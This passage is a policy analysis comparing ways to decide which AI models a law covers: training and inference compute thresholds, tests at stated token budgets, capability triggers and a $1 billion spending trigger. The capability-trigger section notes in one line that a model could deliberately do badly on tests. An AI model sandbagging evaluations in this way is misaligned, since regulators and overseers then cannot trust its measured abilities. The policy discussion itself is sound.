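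Either kind of training threshold gives early warning. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* points out that regulators have been able to use what goes into a model's training to predict roughly what kind of advance it will bring. Such predictions become less reliable when much of the model's ability comes from inference.

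### Testing at stated budgets

Regulators could leave the threshold alone and make developers test each covered model with as much inference compute as users can buy, or more. The EU's code of practice already expects developers to account for inference compute in their evaluations. Developers would also have to state how much they used, because the results mean little without that figure.

For example, the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Testers can record how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded and work out how many attempts had succeeded by 2 million or 10 million tokens, so they don't need separate runs with smaller limits. This assumes the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller limit.

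The highest budget customers can buy is a sensible minimum for the test. For an open model, the tester can start from what a plausible attacker could afford. The tester then checks whether the success rate is still rising at the limit. If it has flattened, more tokens probably won't help much with the same software. If it is still rising, as it was in the institute's tests, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

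Testers can cautiously extrapolate a rising success curve to higher token counts. In the institute's earlier illustration, a model's success rate reaches 30% at 50 million tokens and rises by about 18 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens. That trend would give 48% at 500 million tokens, though the curve may flatten before then.

Extrapolating the time horizon is riskier. If the horizon kept growing at the rate the institute estimated between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, 500 million tokens would be enough for tasks that take a person about 62 hours. Checking this figure would require building tasks several times longer than the institute's longest. An extrapolation like this is a good reason to run another test, but not to declare a model safe.

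Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed. To show that a hundred attempts have less than an even chance of success, the tester would need about 430 failures in a row. At the institute's average of $10 an attempt, that would cost about $4,300 for one task.

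A law would also have to specify when to repeat the tests. On the 18-point trend, raising the budget by 10% adds less than one point, while doubling it adds about five. Retesting after every small change would waste effort, but the law could require developers to retest before offering twice the tested budget. Developers could also avoid most repeats by testing at ten times the planned budget from the start. New tools or better agent software can matter as much as tokens, so Heim and Koessler's advice to retest improved versions periodically is still useful.

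This approach doesn't change which models the law covers. If the threshold stayed at 10^25, a developer could release another model like R1 without running any of these tests.

### Using capability as the trigger

A law could impose duties on any model that reaches a certain score on a test, whatever its training compute. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities works partly this way, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address.

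Nobody can tell whether the law applies to a model until someone tests it, so someone must first decide which models to test. If every developer has to test, the law has already placed one of its main burdens on all of them. If only large developers have to test, size or training compute is still the first filter.

Compute costs wouldn't necessarily prevent widespread testing. If a full set of hacking tests costs $10,000 per model, testing all 324 models above 10^23 FLOP would cost about $3.2 million. But that estimate covers only one kind of risk, and it excludes staff costs and the modified versions that other people make from these models.

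Capability triggers can discourage the research they depend on. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that if finding a dangerous property brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. This would be especially harmful because the public relies on large developers for much of what it knows about their models. The paper adds that dangerous properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

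Heim and Koessler point to other problems with using tests as a first filter. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, small changes in a prompt can change the result, and researchers disagree about which tests are adequate. A company could also choose favourable tests, or a model could deliberately do badly.

A capability trigger also needs a stated inference budget. Suppose a law covers any model that succeeds on 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The model in the institute's illustration would reach 20% at about 14 million tokens, so the law would cover it if the tester allowed 50 million tokens but not if the tester stopped at 10 million. The law would have to specify the budget, the tools and the number of attempts.

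These problems are smaller when capability is a second ground for applying the law. A regulator could act on evidence from a public institute, a researcher or an actual attack, without making every developer test first. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a trigger for clearly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable, though they think lawmakers should write it cautiously.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

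Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the law identify companies than models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration. The American state laws already have a revenue test, but it applies only to companies that have also passed the compute threshold.

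Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their argument with the effect of reasoning on compute thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks that it and its successors, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below 10^25. Lawmakers could try to improve the count, but they would face new questions as the technology changed. For example, if a model keeps learning while people use it, they would have to decide whether all the compute used to run it counts as training. If it does, the threshold would cover so many models that it would hardly distinguish between them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the list of leading companies changes more slowly than training methods and is easier for legislators to follow.

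Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks don't come from a single model. Dozens of small models may work together, an employee may sabotage safety systems, or a foreign government may steal a training secret. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A model whose developer can raise its reasoning budget after release is more like a bank's product than like a drug, which doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory.

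Under this approach, a company might have to report regularly on new capabilities in any model it is training, storing or running, and to report major decisions likely to make a model much more capable. Letting an agent run for ten hours instead of ten minutes could be such a decision, and nobody would have to decide whether the result was a new model.

A $1 billion trigger would probably cover fewer companies than the current thresholds do. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price, a training run that reaches the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a company could pay for 14 of them and stay below $1 billion. This estimate excludes staff and experiments, but a company could still pass that threshold with far less than $1 billion.

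Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed version, in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the law. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that Anthropic used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Claude Opus 4 and 5 × 10^25 to train the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. If these estimates are right, training Opus 4 would also bring Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4 under the law.

A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related firms as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. Lawfare describes another company-based design, under consideration in the US executive branch, in which a self-regulatory body would write binding rules for all frontier developers. That body would still need a test for membership.

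The more serious objection is that a small firm can run a powerful open model without ever coming near $1 billion. Renting eight H100 chips costs about $350 a day at Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 an hour for each chip. At the 8% utilisation in the earlier example, and ignoring the compute used for attention, those chips could process enough tokens with gpt-oss-120b each day for about a hundred hacking attempts of 50 million tokens each.

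Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a broader version of this objection, in which dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, because their models would pose new or greater risks. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and warn that strict limits on owning or using models could threaten personal liberty.

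A spending trigger covers an open model if its developer is large enough. Such a trigger could have required OpenAI to test gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. It misses models from smaller developers and improvements that other people make after release. An inference threshold would miss these too, because no host would be counting the compute. Ansari cites an argument that restricting access to open models, without controls on hardware, only moves the risk elsewhere.

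### How the options compare

The ratings for training compute and capability tests draw on a first-pass ranking by Heim and Koessler. That ranking doesn't cover company spending or inference compute, so the ratings for those are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Option | Known in advance | Tied to capability | Checkable | Hard to outgrow | Light on low-risk developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
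| Lower training threshold | Yes | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Tests of covered models at stated budgets | Yes | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | High |
| Capability trigger | No | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low if everyone must test |
| Spending trigger of $1 billion | Yes | Low to medium | Medium to high | Medium | High |
| Inference threshold per task | Yes, if the company sets the limit | Low to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
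| Inference threshold on total use | No | Low | Medium | Low | Low to medium |

Training compute is easy to check only for someone with access to a company's or cloud provider's records. Epoch AI estimates some undisclosed figures from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, but it doesn't use this method for reasoning models because inference also raises their scores. Even for GPT-4.5, Epoch's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP is about a third of the figure implied by Ord's remark that the model used ten times GPT-4's compute. The two figures fall on opposite sides of the American threshold.

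Auditors can check spending too, but they need rules for dividing shared costs. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion on chips and uses them for both research and customers. If it assigns 40% of the cost to research, it reports $600 million and stays below the limit, but at 70% it reports $1.05 billion and is covered.

A spending trigger can also go out of date faster than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of the largest training run had been roughly tripling each year. A smaller company whose research spending grew at that rate from $100 million would pass $1 billion in just over two years, perhaps while still well behind the leaders.

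Better training methods don't make a capability trigger obsolete, because the trigger depends on what the model can do. But it still needs to be updated, because its tests can become too easy and, as Heim and Koessler point out, the same ability may pose less risk as defences improve. Tests of covered models need to be updated for the same reasons, and they need larger token budgets as models learn to use more tokens.

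A per-task inference threshold gets a middle rating for its burden on low-risk developers because it would cover many harmless products. A small company whose agent spends days updating old software might have to pay for a round of hacking tests, while it would have no duties under a $1 billion spending trigger.
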